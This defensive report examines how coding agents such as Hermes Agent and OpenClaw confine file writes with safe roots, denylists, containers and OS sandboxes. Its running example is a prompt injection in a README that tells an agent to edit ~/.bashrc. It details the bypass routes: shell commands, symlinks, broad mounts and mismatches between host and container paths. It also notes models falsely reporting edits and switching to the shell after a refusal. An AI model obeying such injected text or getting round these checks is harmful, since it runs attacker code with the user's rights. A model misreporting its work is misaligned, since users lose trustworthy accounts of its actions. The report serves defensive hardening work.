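# Confining an AI agent's file writes: safe root directories and container sandboxes

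## What are safe roots and container sandboxes, and what attack are they meant to stop?

Safe roots and container sandboxes both limit which files an AI agent can change. A safe root is a directory, and the agent's own code blocks writes outside it. In a container sandbox, the operating system gives the agent's processes a restricted view of the machine. Both guard against attacks in which text planted in something the agent reads can steer it into changing a file that its user never meant it to touch.

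### Agents, tools and paths

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the program that runs those tools. The model only produces text. To change a file, it outputs a tool call, a short structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. The program carries out the call and passes the result back to the model. A write tool creates or edits a file at a path the model supplies. A terminal tool runs shell commands the model supplies, so it can do nearly everything a person at the keyboard could, including editing files.

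A path is an address in the machine's tree of directories. An absolute path such as /home/ana/app/README.md starts from the top of the tree, written "/", while a relative path starts from the process's current directory. Two dots stand for the parent directory, so /home/ana/app/../.bashrc leads to /home/ana/.bashrc. A symbolic link is a directory entry that redirects to another path. If the app directory holds a link called "notes" that points to /home/ana, then /home/ana/app/notes/.bashrc leads to the same file. The resolved path is the file's real location, after the system has followed every ".." and symbolic link. Paths are hard to check largely because many different strings can lead to the same file.

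Suppose Ana, a developer, downloads a stranger's project and asks her agent to get it running. The agent's workspace, the directory it is meant to work in, is /home/ana/app. The installation notes in the project's README include an instruction for AI agents to add a certain line to /home/ana/.bashrc. The agent has to read the README to do its job, and the model may treat that instruction as a request from Ana. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email whose hidden text directs an agent to forward the user's messages. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because one email can go to a thousand inboxes, and a README in a popular project can reach as many people.

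The .bashrc file sits in Ana's home directory, one level above the workspace, and holds commands for bash, the usual shell on Linux. Bash runs them whenever Ana opens an interactive terminal, and on many systems the login scripts run them too. The write tool has only added a line of text to this file, but the next time Ana opens a terminal, the shell runs that line with all of her rights, outside the agent and without a tool call that anyone could inspect. *Bad Vibes*, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's slides on security flaws in coding agents, lists .bashrc and the Windows Startup folder as places where a write outside the project can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. Ordinary file permissions don't prevent this, because the agent runs under Ana's account, which is allowed to edit her startup file.

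### How often injected instructions work

Developers train models to ignore such instructions. If the training always worked, they would have much less need to restrict an agent's access to files.

In September 2026 Anthropic published results from Shade, an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan builds to test agents on coding tasks. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. A strengthened version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 scenarios. Filters that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them reduced the rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

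These results come from an attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, and Anthropic calls the threat model highly permissive. All the successful attacks also went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A safety classifier diverts requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work to that model, and it diverted about 64% of requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but those requests weren't a fair sample of attacks, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. Users also get the whole system, including the older model.

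Attacks succeed much less often on a fixed benchmark collected from public competitions, at 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. These rates are probably closer to what Ana faces from a stranger's README. The higher figures suggest what an attacker might manage after long rehearsal on the same tasks. Even at 0.1% per reading, a README that a thousand agents read would steer one of them on average, so there is still a reason for containment.

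The risk also depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported Gray Swan's comparison across developers, in which the attack success rate within 15 attacks ran from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Swapping one model for another inside the same agent could therefore raise the risk about fortyfold, but a limit on where the agent can write would stay the same.

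### The safe root

If the safe root is /home/ana/app, the agent's program checks the path in each write call before anything reaches the disk, and refuses to write to /home/ana/.bashrc because that file is outside the directory. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, works this way. According to the *Security* page of its documentation, the environment variable HERMES_WRITE_SAFE_ROOT holds one or more permitted directories. A write anywhere else immediately returns an error to the agent, with no approval prompt and no way to override the refusal from the chat.

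Hermes also has a denylist of paths that it always refuses to write to, even inside a safe root. If Ana made her whole home directory the safe root, the agent still could not use its write tools to replace her private SSH key. A safe root limited to the workspace also protects files outside it that nobody thought to put on the denylist.

The protection applies only to tools that perform the check, which in Hermes are write_file and patch. The terminal tool runs as the same operating-system user, so a shell command can overwrite a file that the write tools would refuse. Nous Research says the write guards reduce accidental damage and give the model a clear signal to stop, but do not sandbox a hostile or compromised agent.

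### The container

A container is a group of processes that have their own view of files, processes and network, provided by the kernel, the core of the operating system. They still share the kernel of the host (the user's machine and account, outside any sandbox). A process in the container has no ordinary way to name a host file outside that view. Ana would normally make her workspace visible in the container through a bind mount, which exposes a host directory inside so that writes to it change the host's files. If she mounts only /home/ana/app, the path /home/ana/.bashrc inside the container leads either nowhere or to a different file belonging to the container. This applies to every process in the container, whichever tool started it.

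An OS-level sandbox is a lighter alternative to a full container. It applies kernel rules on what a process may read or write; bubblewrap and Landlock provide such rules on Linux, and Seatbelt does on macOS. According to Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, coding agents' sandboxes on Linux typically let agents read files outside the workspace but not write to them, which is enough to protect .bashrc from changes.

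### Why "chroot-style" is a loose name

Describing a safe root as "chroot-style" can be misleading. The name comes from chroot, a Unix system call that also appears to confine a program to one directory. It changes the directory that a process, and every child process it starts, treats as "/". If a process made /home/ana/app its root, it would find the README at /README.md. If it requested /home/ana/.bashrc, the kernel would look for /home/ana/app/home/ana/.bashrc, which presumably does not exist.

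That looks like a sandbox, but the maintainers of the Linux man-pages project's *chroot(2)* warn against using it as one. In their words the call "changes an ingredient in the pathname resolution process and does nothing else", and they add that it is not intended for any kind of security purpose. They have several reasons:

- The call leaves the process's working directory where it was. That directory may lie outside the new root, and relative paths start from it.
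- Files that the process already had open stay open, and can give access to things outside the tree.
- If someone moves a directory out of the tree while a process is working in it, the process can get out along with it.
- A process with superuser rights can leave the new root by itself.

Server programs used to confine themselves with chroot before opening paths from untrusted users. An AI agent is in a similar position when it has a path that may have come from a README. The confinement worked only if nobody moved a directory out of the chroot directory.

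The term "chroot-style" describes the aim of a safe root better than its mechanism. A safe root does less than chroot because the agent's program refuses to make certain calls, while the kernel looks up paths as before. A shell command that the agent launches inherits no restriction from the safe root, whereas the child of a process that has called chroot inherits the new root. The two also treat a forbidden path differently. Under chroot, /home/ana/.bashrc refers to a different place, but under a safe root it still refers to Ana's file and the tool returns an error.

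### Two grades of attacker

Whether a safe root is enough depends on what the attacker can do once the model has followed the planted text. The weaker attacker can influence only the path and content passed to a write tool. Apart from any links that came with the downloaded project, the directories are as Ana left them, and nothing changes them while the program is checking a path. A carefully written check has a good chance of stopping this attacker because all the information it needs is available when it runs.

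The stronger attacker also has code running in the workspace. A coding agent has to be able to edit the project, and it usually runs the project's tests and build scripts too. The planted text can therefore lead the agent to make an ordinary-looking change to a test file inside the safe root, and the attacker's code runs when the agent next runs the tests. If the stranger's project contained such code from the start, building the project is enough to run it, even if the model follows no injected instructions.

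If that code runs on the host with no sandbox, it can bypass the safe root and edit .bashrc directly. If it runs inside a sandbox, it cannot reach .bashrc, but it can still create, rename and delete things in the workspace, including symbolic links, while the write tool is relying on them. In their threat model for agents with a sandboxed terminal, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman assume that the attacker runs arbitrary code inside the sandbox and keeps every other capability the agent has. They consider this still within the prompt-injection scenario, which seems right for an agent that runs tests.

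### Where the tools run

An agent's tools don't all have to run in the same place. The table shows what happens under three common placements if the agent follows the README's instruction. It assumes that any safe root is /home/ana/app, that its check works as intended, and that the workspace is the only host directory the container can access.

| Placement | The write tool tries to change .bashrc | A terminal command tries to change .bashrc |
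|---|---|---|
| All tools on the host | Succeeds, unless a safe root or denylist refuses it | Succeeds, unless a check on commands stops it |
| Terminal tool in a sandbox, write tool on the host | Succeeds, unless a safe root or denylist refuses it | The kernel blocks it |
| Whole agent in a container | Cannot reach the host's file | Cannot reach the host's file |

In the middle row, which is the arrangement that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman draw, only the terminal tool runs inside the sandbox. The tools that read, write and delete files run outside it, in the host environment. A user who reads that an agent "runs in a sandbox" may therefore wrongly suppose that the sandbox covers everything the agent does. A plausible reason for the split is that shell commands are much harder to predict than calls to a write tool the vendor wrote itself. The kernel blocks a shell command that writes to the home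 directory, but the main guard on .bashrc is then a check in application code, which has to work in a directory that sandboxed code can rearrange.

Moving the whole agent into a container removes that gap, and the safe root is then a second barrier inside the first. According to Nous Research's documentation, the official Hermes image for Docker, a widely used container system, works this way, with the safe root at /opt/data by default. Much still depends on what the user mounts. If Ana mounts /home/ana instead of /home/ana/app for convenience, her real .bashrc is visible inside the container, and if the mount is writable, the terminal tool can change it just as it could on the host.

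## How does a safe root decide whether to allow a write?

A safe-root check turns the path in a write call into the file's real location, then compares that location with a list of permitted directories. In Ana's case, the safe root is /home/ana/app, and the model has followed the stranger's README and called the write tool to edit ~/.bashrc.

### The check, step by step

Implementations differ in detail, but a sound one has roughly six steps.

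1. Expand "~". The tilde is a shell abbreviation for the user's home directory, and the kernel gives it no special meaning. If the program passed on ~/.bashrc unchanged, the kernel would look for a directory literally named "~". The program therefore replaces it with /home/ana.
2. Make the path absolute. A relative path has to start from the directory that the write itself will start from. The agent's terminal session may have moved somewhere else in the meantime, and a check that starts from the wrong place examines the wrong file.
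3. Resolve the path. The program follows every symbolic link and ".." from left to right, as the kernel would. If "notes" is a link to /home/ana, then /home/ana/app/notes/../plan.txt leads to /home/plan.txt, although on paper "notes" and ".." seem to cancel out. When the tool is about to create a new file, the program resolves the part of the path that already exists and adds the remaining names.
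4. Compare the result with each root, one whole component at a time. The components of Ana's root are "home", "ana" and "app", and a file is inside if its resolved path begins with exactly those three. The path /home/ana/app-old/plan.txt begins with the same characters as the root, but its third component is different, so it is outside.
5. Look up the resolved path on the denylist.
6. Write to the resolved path, or return an error to the model without opening anything.

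In pseudocode:

```
roots = [resolve(expand_home(r)) for each configured root r]

check_write(path):
    path = expand_home(path)
    path = make_absolute(path, working_directory)
    real = resolve(path)              # follows links and ".."

    if roots is not empty and no root contains real:
        refuse: "outside the safe root"
    if real is on the denylist:
        refuse: "protected file"
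    write to real

contains(root, real):
    real begins with all the components of root, in order
```

For the README's request, step 1 gives /home/ana/.bashrc, which is already absolute and contains no links on Ana's machine. Its third component is ".bashrc", but the root's is "app", so the program refuses the write.

The first line of the pseudocode resolves the roots as well as the requested path. On macOS, for instance, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp. If the program didn't resolve a root of /tmp, every file in it would still resolve to a path beginning with /private, and the program would refuse every write there. A write has to pass both the root check and the denylist, so their order affects only which error the model receives. If nobody has configured a root, only the denylist applies.

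The check takes only a few lines of code, but a mistake in any step can allow a write outside the safe root. Another process may also change the directories between the check and the write.

### Hermes Agent's safe root

A user can list several roots in HERMES_WRITE_SAFE_ROOT, separated by colons on Unix and semicolons on Windows. A write is acceptable if it falls inside any of them. Hermes has a separate system that asks the user to approve dangerous shell commands, but safe-root refusals bypass it, according to Nous Research's *Environment Variables Reference*.

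The variable is optional, and an ordinary installation leaves it unset. When it is unset, Hermes's write tools can change any file that Ana's account can change, except those on the denylist.

The exception is the official Docker image, whose safe root is /opt/data, a directory that the user mounts from the host. Nous Research's *Hermes Docker Setup* lists the directory's contents, including the configuration, API keys, conversation history, skills and scheduled jobs. This root confines the write tools to the mounted volume, but it covers much more than a single project. Hermes's own code is in /opt/hermes and doesn't depend on the safe root for protection, because the superuser owns that directory and the account that runs the agent can only read it.

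### The Hermes denylist

The denylist applies whether or not the user has set a root. It covers credentials that belong to the operating system and other programs. Nous Research's examples include the ~/.ssh directory, stored credentials for Amazon's cloud and Kubernetes, and /etc/sudoers, the file that determines who may act as administrator. The denylist also covers Hermes's own secrets, such as the .env file with its API keys, cached entries from password managers, and the records of who may send the agent messages.

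In these entries, "~" stands for more than one directory. Hermes can run with its HOME variable pointing to a separate directory for each profile, so a denylist built from HOME alone would miss the keys in Ana's real home. The denylist covers the account's real home, the profile's home and the homes of named accounts such as root.

Resolving certain device-style paths makes Windows contact another machine and try to log in, which can leak a hash of the user's password. This can happen before step 3 finishes, so Hermes rejects these paths based on their raw text, for reads as well as writes.

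The SSH client's config file is the only file in ~/.ssh that Hermes can edit with the user's approval. It contains no private keys, and people often ask an agent to edit it, for example to add a short name for a server. But it can contain directives that run commands, so Hermes asks before each change unless the user has already given standing approval. If nobody is there to answer, as in a background job, Hermes refuses.

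Shell startup files are not among the examples, so with the variable unset, an agent following the README's instruction to edit .bashrc would probably succeed, even with the denylist working as designed.

The denylist has also missed one of Hermes's own files. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.16.0 &lt; 0.17.0 Credential Store Overwrite via File-Write Tool* (2026) reports that the guards in version 0.16.0 left out auth.json, where Hermes stores credentials. Someone who could influence the messages the agent read could make it overwrite the file with its write tool. VulnCheck says version 0.17.0 fixed this, but Nous Research's current documentation still lists auth.json among the files the agent may write but not read, so it would be unwise to rely on the denylist to protect it. A safe root of /home/ana/app protects auth.json without naming it, because the file is in /home/ana/.hermes, outside that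 root.

### Five requests

The table applies the check to five requests on Ana's machine, with no container. The safe root is /home/ana/app except in the fourth row, where Ana has set it to her whole home directory.

| Request | Resolved path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write tool: README.md | /home/ana/app/README.md | Allowed: inside the root and not on the denylist |
| Write tool: ~/.bashrc | /home/ana/.bashrc | Refused: outside the root |
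| Write tool: /home/ana/app/../.bashrc | /home/ana/.bashrc | Refused: outside the root, although the text of the path begins with it |
| Write tool: ~/.ssh/id_rsa, with the root set to /home/ana | /home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa | Refused: inside the root, but on the denylist |
| Terminal tool: a shell command that adds a line to /home/ana/.bashrc | The check does not run | The write goes through, unless a separate check on commands stops it |

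The wide root in the fourth row removes most of the protection, although Ana's private key would still be safe. The request in the second row would also fall inside that root, and .bashrc does not appear in the published examples from the denylist, so the agent could probably write to her startup file.

### The terminal tool as a way round

The last row shows the method's main limit. The shell opens files without going through the agent's program, so a command can change even a file on the denylist. Hermes also has a tool that runs scripts written by the model, and these scripts can open files directly too.

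If the safe root refuses a write, the model may make the same edit with a shell command to finish its task, even if an attacker hasn't asked it to use the shell.

Hermes compares shell commands with a list of dangerous patterns, and by default a second model allows each matching command, blocks it or refers it to the user. The published patterns include redirecting output into /etc, ~/.ssh or Hermes's own .env file. They don't include .bashrc, and no list of patterns can cover every way to write a file from a shell.

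Nous Research acknowledges this limit and describes the write guards as defence in depth, meaning one layer among several that each reduce the risk. Under the security policy for Hermes Agent, only the operating system counts as a security boundary against an adversarial model. The policy describes any component in the agent's process that screens the model's output as "a heuristic operating on an attacker-influenced string".

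That description fits the safe root, since a path in a tool call is such a string. But whether a resolved path lies inside a directory has a definite answer, unlike whether a shell command is dangerous, so the check is not guesswork. Its main weakness is that many writes never go through it.

Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* recommends that users who need containment run commands somewhere other than the host, such as a container. The file tools then run there too.

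### OpenClaw's workspace-only option

OpenClaw, another agent that people run on their own machines, has a similar control that also limits reading. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the tools.fs.workspaceOnly setting restricts the read, write, edit and apply_patch tools to the workspace, and applies the same limit to images that OpenClaw loads automatically into a prompt. The setting can therefore stop the model from reading private files outside the workspace through these tools, which Hermes's safe root is not designed to do.

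This setting is optional too. GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026), an entry in a security advisory database, lists it as off by default. A narrower setting is on by default and stops apply_patch, which makes edits written in a patch format, from writing or deleting outside the workspace. The ordinary write and edit tools are therefore not confined to the workspace unless the user changes the defaults. OpenClaw advises against using a home directory as the workspace.

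An agent can also use the shell to get around restrictions on its file tools. OpenClaw lets users forbid individual tools by name, but its *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that forbidding write, edit and apply_patch does not make shell commands read-only if exec, the terminal tool, is still available. For a read-only agent, it recommends also forbidding the tools that run commands, unless a sandbox or another boundary on the host already prevents writes.

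OpenClaw uses a shared library called fs-safe for its security-sensitive file operations. In the pseudocode above, the program tests a path and then writes to it. With fs-safe, the caller instead gives a name within the root directory to a handle, an object that stands for that directory, and the library does both the checking and the file operation. The parts of OpenClaw therefore don't each need their own comparison of path strings, which is easy to get wrong.

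OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* lists the library's other protections:

- It rejects relative paths that climb out of the root with "..", and absolute paths where the caller should have given only a bare name.
- It refuses symbolic links, and hard links (second names for the same file), in operations whose policy forbids them.
- It checks a file's identity on opening it, in operations that read or return the contents.
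- It saves configuration and state by writing a temporary file beside the old one and then renaming it, so that a crash does not leave half a file.

OpenClaw calls fs-safe a "library guardrail" and says it is not a sandbox. The library is intended for OpenClaw's own trusted code that receives paths from untrusted sources, such as a model or a plugin. An optional helper process, off by default, makes it harder for another program to swap directories during an operation. If hostile users share the machine, OpenClaw recommends separate operating-system accounts, separate machines or a sandbox.

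### What the check does well

Despite these limits, a safe root is useful partly because its error messages are clear. Hermes returns an error with the path and an explanation that it is outside HERMES_WRITE_SAFE_ROOT, so the model can stop and tell Ana. It returns a different message for protected credential files. A container usually gives less help. If /home/ana/.bashrc doesn't exist inside it, the agent may create a new file there and report that the edit succeeded.

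Even if the error is clear, Ana may not hear about it, because the model may still say it made the change. By default, Hermes adds a footer to the agent's reply listing any failed write_file and patch calls that no later write fixed. Nous Research tells users to trust this footer over the model's summary.

The check adds only a few file-system lookups to each write, and Ana can turn on the protection with one setting, without building a container image.

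A safe root can also allow writes to some of a person's directories and block writes to others, which ordinary file permissions can't easily do. The restriction applies only to the agent's write tools, so Ana's text editor can still open .bashrc, and the agent's program can still keep its logs and conversation history outside the workspace. This is often all the protection she needs against mistakes, such as a model picking the wrong directory or tidying up a file it should have left alone.

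### The cost of a narrow root

The best root for stopping the README's request contains only the workspace. But Hermes also keeps its own state in files, by default under ~/.hermes. With the root set to /home/ana/app, the write tools can't edit the agent's saved skills, a profile's scripts, or the file that stores scheduled jobs. Each attempt fails with the same error as the README's request. Nous Research says it is a common mistake to point the variable at a project and still expect the agent to maintain its schedules and skills.

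Hermes also has a dedicated tool for managing scheduled jobs, and Nous Research tells users to prefer it to editing the schedule file directly. But planted text can also include instructions to schedule a job through that tool, and the safe root cannot block this.

The guide for personal and work machines suggests adding Hermes's home directory as a second root, which for Ana would be /home/ana/app:/home/ana/.hermes. The agent can then save its skills again, but it can also do so when the model is following instructions in a stranger's README. The second root also lets the write tools change config.yaml, which holds Hermes's approval settings. The .env file, where the guide suggests storing the safe-root setting, remains on the denylist, so the write tools can't use the second root to remove their own limit.

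The workspace alone seems the better safe root for an agent that reads strangers' projects. Ana loses the convenience of having the agent update its skills as it works, but she could add the second root for sessions in which it handles only her own material.

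## What does a container confine that a safe root does not?

A safe root covers only the tools that run its check, whereas a container covers every process that starts inside it, including the shell, a test script that the shell launches, and any program that the script compiles and runs. A container doesn't depend on tools running a check, because the kernel uses a different directory tree to look up every path that a contained process opens.

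### How the kernel builds the container's tree

A Linux directory tree combines several file systems, each attached, or mounted, at some directory. The kernel keeps a table of these mounts, and a mount namespace is a separate table that applies only to the processes in it. When Docker starts a container, it creates a new mount namespace, makes the container's own directory tree the root, and detaches the host's tree. No path then leads to Ana's real /home/ana, because no mount in the new table gives access to it. Chroot changes only the starting point and leaves the host's tree attached. Child processes inherit their parent's namespace, so a shell command has the same limits as the program that launched it.

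The new root comes from an image, a packaged file tree that usually holds a small operating system and some tools. Docker puts an empty writable layer over the image. When a process edits one of the image's files, the kernel copies the file into that layer and changes the copy, so the image never changes. New files go into the layer too. Removing the container deletes the layer, and the next container from the same image starts without those changes.

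Users can add other mounts to this tree, such as bind mounts of host directories. A volume is similar to a bind mount, except that Docker manages the storage and picks its location. A tmpfs is a temporary file system held in memory. Docker can also make a mount read-only, and the kernel then blocks every write through it from any process. Docker's *Advanced configurations*, a guide to its sandboxes for coding agents, describes a setup that gives an agent read-only access to datasets and a writable directory for the models it trains. Another example mounts the user's Amazon cloud credentials read-only, which stops the agent from changing them but not from reading them.

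The result of a write therefore depends on which mount the path leads to:

| Where the path leads | Example in Hermes's Docker container | Do the host's files change? | Does the write last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable layer | /usr/local/bin/formatter | No | It survives a restart, but not removal of the container |
| tmpfs | /tmp/build.log | No | It disappears when the container stops |
| Writable bind mount | /workspace/README.md, with Ana's project mounted at /workspace | Yes, immediately | Yes, even after removal of the container |
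| Read-only bind mount | /data/train.csv, with a dataset mounted at /data | No, the kernel refuses the write | There is nothing to keep |

The writable layer does occupy space on the host's disk, but in Docker's own storage, where none of Ana's programs look for their files.

### Hermes's Docker settings

Hermes can send its commands to a Docker container, a setup its documentation calls the Docker backend. The processes in that container run as root, the superuser, unless Ana changes a setting. Linux divides the superuser's powers into several dozen capabilities, and a container's root can have only some of them. A process without the capability to mount file systems, for example, cannot attach a new directory or make a read-only mount writable.

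Nous Research publishes the restrictions that Hermes applies to each container:

- Hermes drops all capabilities and restores three. DAC_OVERRIDE lets the container's root ignore file permissions, so that it can write to mounted directories belonging to the host user. CHOWN and FOWNER let it change files' owners and permissions, which package managers need to do.
- The no-new-privileges option prevents a process from gaining rights by running a program that carries them, such as sudo.
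- The container can hold at most 256 processes, so a command that keeps copying itself cannot tie up the host.
- Temporary directories are tmpfs mounts with size limits: 512 MB for /tmp and 256 MB for /var/tmp. Programs can run from /tmp, because package builds need that, but not from /var/tmp.

By default the container also gets one processor core, 5 GB of memory and up to 50 GB of disk, though the disk limit works only with certain storage setups.

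The restored capabilities matter once a host directory is mounted in the container. On an ordinary Linux installation of Docker, they let the container's root user overwrite a file in Ana's project even if she has marked it read-only. New files in the mounted directory also belong to root on the host, and Nous Research notes that users then need administrator rights to edit them. The docker_run_as_host_user setting runs the container under Ana's user ID instead. Her files then keep their ordinary permissions and ownership, but the agent can no longer install system packages.

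The container's root file system is writable. Nous Research's *Tools & Toolsets* lists a read-only root among the protections, but the published flags don't include one. A commit note from March 2026, shown with *Contributing to Hermes Agent* (2026), justifies leaving it out on the grounds that the container is already isolated from the host and that comparable products don't use a read-only root either. Package installs can also fail under a read-only root, according to Mastra, a framework for building agents. The choice makes no difference to Ana's .bashrc, since a write to the container's own layer never reaches her files. A read-only root does make a write to the wrong place fail visibly, and it makes the arrangement easier to reason about. Helix, another agent framework, uses one, so its documentation can describe the bind mount as the only surface through which the container can write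 to the host.

The container_persistent setting determines how long the agent's work lasts. When it is on, which is the default, Hermes keeps one container running across conversations and after the program exits. The container's /workspace and /root directories are bind mounts from a folder under ~/.hermes/sandboxes/docker on the host, so their contents remain after the container is removed. When the setting is off, each session gets a new container with its workspace in memory, and Hermes removes the container when the session closes or has been idle too long.

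Neither mode exposes Ana's project, so she has to mount it herself. She can either list it under docker_volumes or turn on docker_mount_cwd_to_workspace, which mounts the directory she launched Hermes from at /workspace.

### Where Hermes's write tools act

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent — Docker* distinguishes running the whole agent inside a container from using the Docker backend, which keeps the agent's program on the host and runs only its commands in a container. With the Docker backend, it isn't obvious whether a write tool acts on the host or in the container. In the agents that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman describe, the write tool acts on the host even though the terminal tool is sandboxed.

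Hermes's write tools act in the container. According to Nous Research, every terminal, file and script call goes through docker exec, Docker's command for running a program in an existing container. This matches the source code, in which the *File Operations Module* turns each file operation into a shell command and passes it to whichever backend is in use. The command for writing a file puts the content in a temporary file next to the target, then renames that file to replace the target.

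As of July 2026, write_file runs the safe-root check inside Hermes's own program on the host, then sends the write to the container. The check follows symbolic links on the host, but the write follows those in the container. If the two directory trees differ, the write may change a different file from the one whose path was checked.

For container backends, the *File Tools Module* solves part of this problem by normalizing paths without following links on the host. According to a comment, a host link at /workspace, for instance, could otherwise change the path before Docker receives it. But the check still doesn't account for where the container's own links lead.

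If Ana's safe root is /home/ana/app but her project appears in the container at /workspace, the check refuses a valid edit to /workspace/README.md because that path is outside /home/ana/app. She has to set the safe root to /workspace, the path inside the container.

A link in /workspace that leads to another directory in the container will normally pass the safe root check, because the host has no such link to follow. The write still can't leave the container's tree, but it can reach another writable mount that Ana meant the write tools to avoid. The denylist has a similar gap because it lists locations such as /home/ana/.ssh. If Ana mounts her home directory at /workspace, her private key is at /workspace/.ssh/id_rsa, and a denylist built from home directories probably won't recognise it. Under the Docker backend, the safe root mostly checks the text of a path, and the container limits where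 writes can go.

Some tools run outside the container. The tool that saves the agent's memories, for example, changes files in Hermes's home directory on the host. Hermes Agent's security policy warns operators not to expect a terminal sandbox to contain code that doesn't go through the shell. For agents that read material the operator doesn't control, such as web pages and incoming email, the policy supports sandboxing the whole process. A stranger's README seems to be such material, which favours the official Docker image over the Docker backend alone. The check and the write also use the same file system in the official image, as long as Hermes runs its commands there and not in a second container.

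### The README's request inside a container

Suppose Ana turns on the Docker backend, leaves the safe root unset, and mounts only her project, at /workspace. The README contains an instruction for the agent to add a line to /home/ana/.bashrc.

The container has no /home/ana, so if the model uses write_file, the tool creates that directory and puts a new .bashrc there, in the container's writable layer. The write succeeds, but Ana's real file doesn't change. The model may still report that it updated her startup file, and Hermes's footer won't show the mistake because it lists only failed writes.

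If the model instead runs a shell command on ~/.bashrc, the shell expands "~" to /root, the home directory of the container's user, so the planted line goes into the container's own startup file. In persistent mode that file is stored on the host, under ~/.hermes/sandboxes/docker, but Ana's terminal doesn't read it.

The planted line is still there, though, because the default container outlives the session. Any later shell in the container that reads /root/.bashrc will run the line. By then Ana may be working on something else, and the line can access whatever the container can, including any access tokens she has chosen to forward into it. Nous Research recommends one container per session for users who want the sandbox to separate their conversations.

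Now suppose that Ana mounts her whole home directory at /home/ana to avoid mounting projects one at a time. The same write changes her real .bashrc, and bash runs the line on the host the next time she opens a terminal. The hardening doesn't prevent this. Because Ana owns the file, the container's root needs the DAC_OVERRIDE capability to write to it, and Hermes restores that capability so that root can write to mounted directories. The attacker doesn't need a container escape, a flaw that lets a process out of its container, because the mount already makes Ana's files writable from inside the container.

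If the home directory is mounted at the same path in the container as on the host, a safe root of /home/ana/app still blocks the write_file request, but it doesn't stop the shell command.

Ana could also expose her home directory by accident. If she has turned on docker_mount_cwd_to_workspace and launches Hermes from /home/ana, her real startup file appears in the container as /workspace/.bashrc. The path in the README doesn't point to that file, but a model that searches for it can easily find it.

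An agent's writes can also reach the host without a mount. Hermes can run commands on a remote machine or in some cloud sandboxes, where it can't use bind mounts. It copies its own state there, including skills. When the session ends, it copies changed files back to ~/.hermes, along with any skills the agent wrote in the sandbox. It doesn't copy credential files back, so those on the host stay unchanged.

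### What Hermes gives up by skipping command checks

With the Docker backend, Hermes doesn't check shell commands against its list of dangerous patterns. Nous Research explains that the container is the security boundary: "Destructive commands inside a container can't harm the host."

That is right about files as long as Ana has mounted nothing important as writable. Once her project is mounted at /workspace, a command that deletes the directory's contents deletes her real files. On the host, Hermes would flag a recursive delete as dangerous, and a second model or Ana would have to approve it. In the container, the command runs without approval. Using Docker with the project mounted therefore protects everything outside the project but removes a check on changes to the project itself. Ana may not be able to restore the files from Git, because the .git folder that holds the project's history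 is normally in the same mount.

The check also covered some dangers that have little to do with the host's files, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. The container has network access by default, so a downloaded script can still send out whatever it finds inside the container. Setting docker_network to false removes that access.

The check on commands was never complete, and giving it up for fewer interruptions seems reasonable if the container holds only scratch work, but less so if the mount holds a week of uncommitted work. She can get part of the check back by writing her own deny rules, which Hermes also applies in containers. Using a container doesn't require skipping the check. Helix rejects disallowed commands before they reach its container, and describes this as an addition to the container.

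### Which files in the mount?

The kernel applies its rule to a mount as a whole. If /workspace is writable, the agent can by default change the source code, the build scripts and the .git folder, even though Ana asked only for a corrected README. A safe root has the same weakness, except that it blocks writes to the files on its denylist.

Ana can restrict the agent's writes further by changing the mounts. She could mount the project as writable and then mount its .git folder read-only, so the agent can edit code but not change the repository's history or settings. She would then have to make the commits herself. She could also mount only the subdirectory that the task needs. Either way, she has to decide in advance which files to protect, which is difficult for build scripts because a coding agent often has good reason to edit them.

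### OS-level sandboxes

With an OS-level sandbox, the kernel enforces the limits without a container image or a separate set of installed tools. The agent's commands use the programs already on Ana's machine, at their usual paths.

Like Docker, Bubblewrap creates a new mount namespace, but it can build the directory tree from the host's own directories, for example with everything read-only except the project. With Landlock, a process gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations permitted beneath them, and the directory tree stays unchanged. These limits apply to the process and its children for as long as they run. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile of rules to a process when sandbox-exec launches it.

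In all of these, /home/ana/.bashrc can still refer to the real file. If a shell command tries to add the README's line to it and the rules don't allow the write, the kernel returns an error. The agent gets a clear refusal, as it would from a safe root, but the kernel's rules also cover shell commands.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule denying the Read tool access to ~/.ssh doesn't stop a shell command from printing a key stored there, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Shell commands therefore need to be confined too. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime uses bubblewrap on Linux and sandbox-exec on macOS to restrict commands' file reads and writes to configured paths. It also sends their network traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains. Anthropic presents it as a lightweight option for people who don't want to set up Docker.

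The code editor Zed uses the same mechanisms for its built-in agent. By default, terminal commands can read most of the file system but write only to open project directories and a temporary location, according to Zed's *Sandboxing*. On Linux, /tmp is a fresh file system that Zed clears after each terminal call. Commands have no network access until the user approves it, and they can't open the local sockets that could let them act through another program, such as Docker.

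Zed also sets different permissions for files within the project, which a plain bind mount does not. Sandboxed commands can read the .git folder but can't write to it, even if the user has approved writing everywhere else. On Linux, Zed fixes these rules when it creates the sandbox, so the agent can still create a .git folder in a directory that isn't yet a Git repository.

Zed's sandbox covers only two of the agent's tools, the terminal and the one that fetches web pages. The tools that edit files run outside it, under Zed's permission settings. Hermes's Docker backend covers more because its write tools also run in the container.

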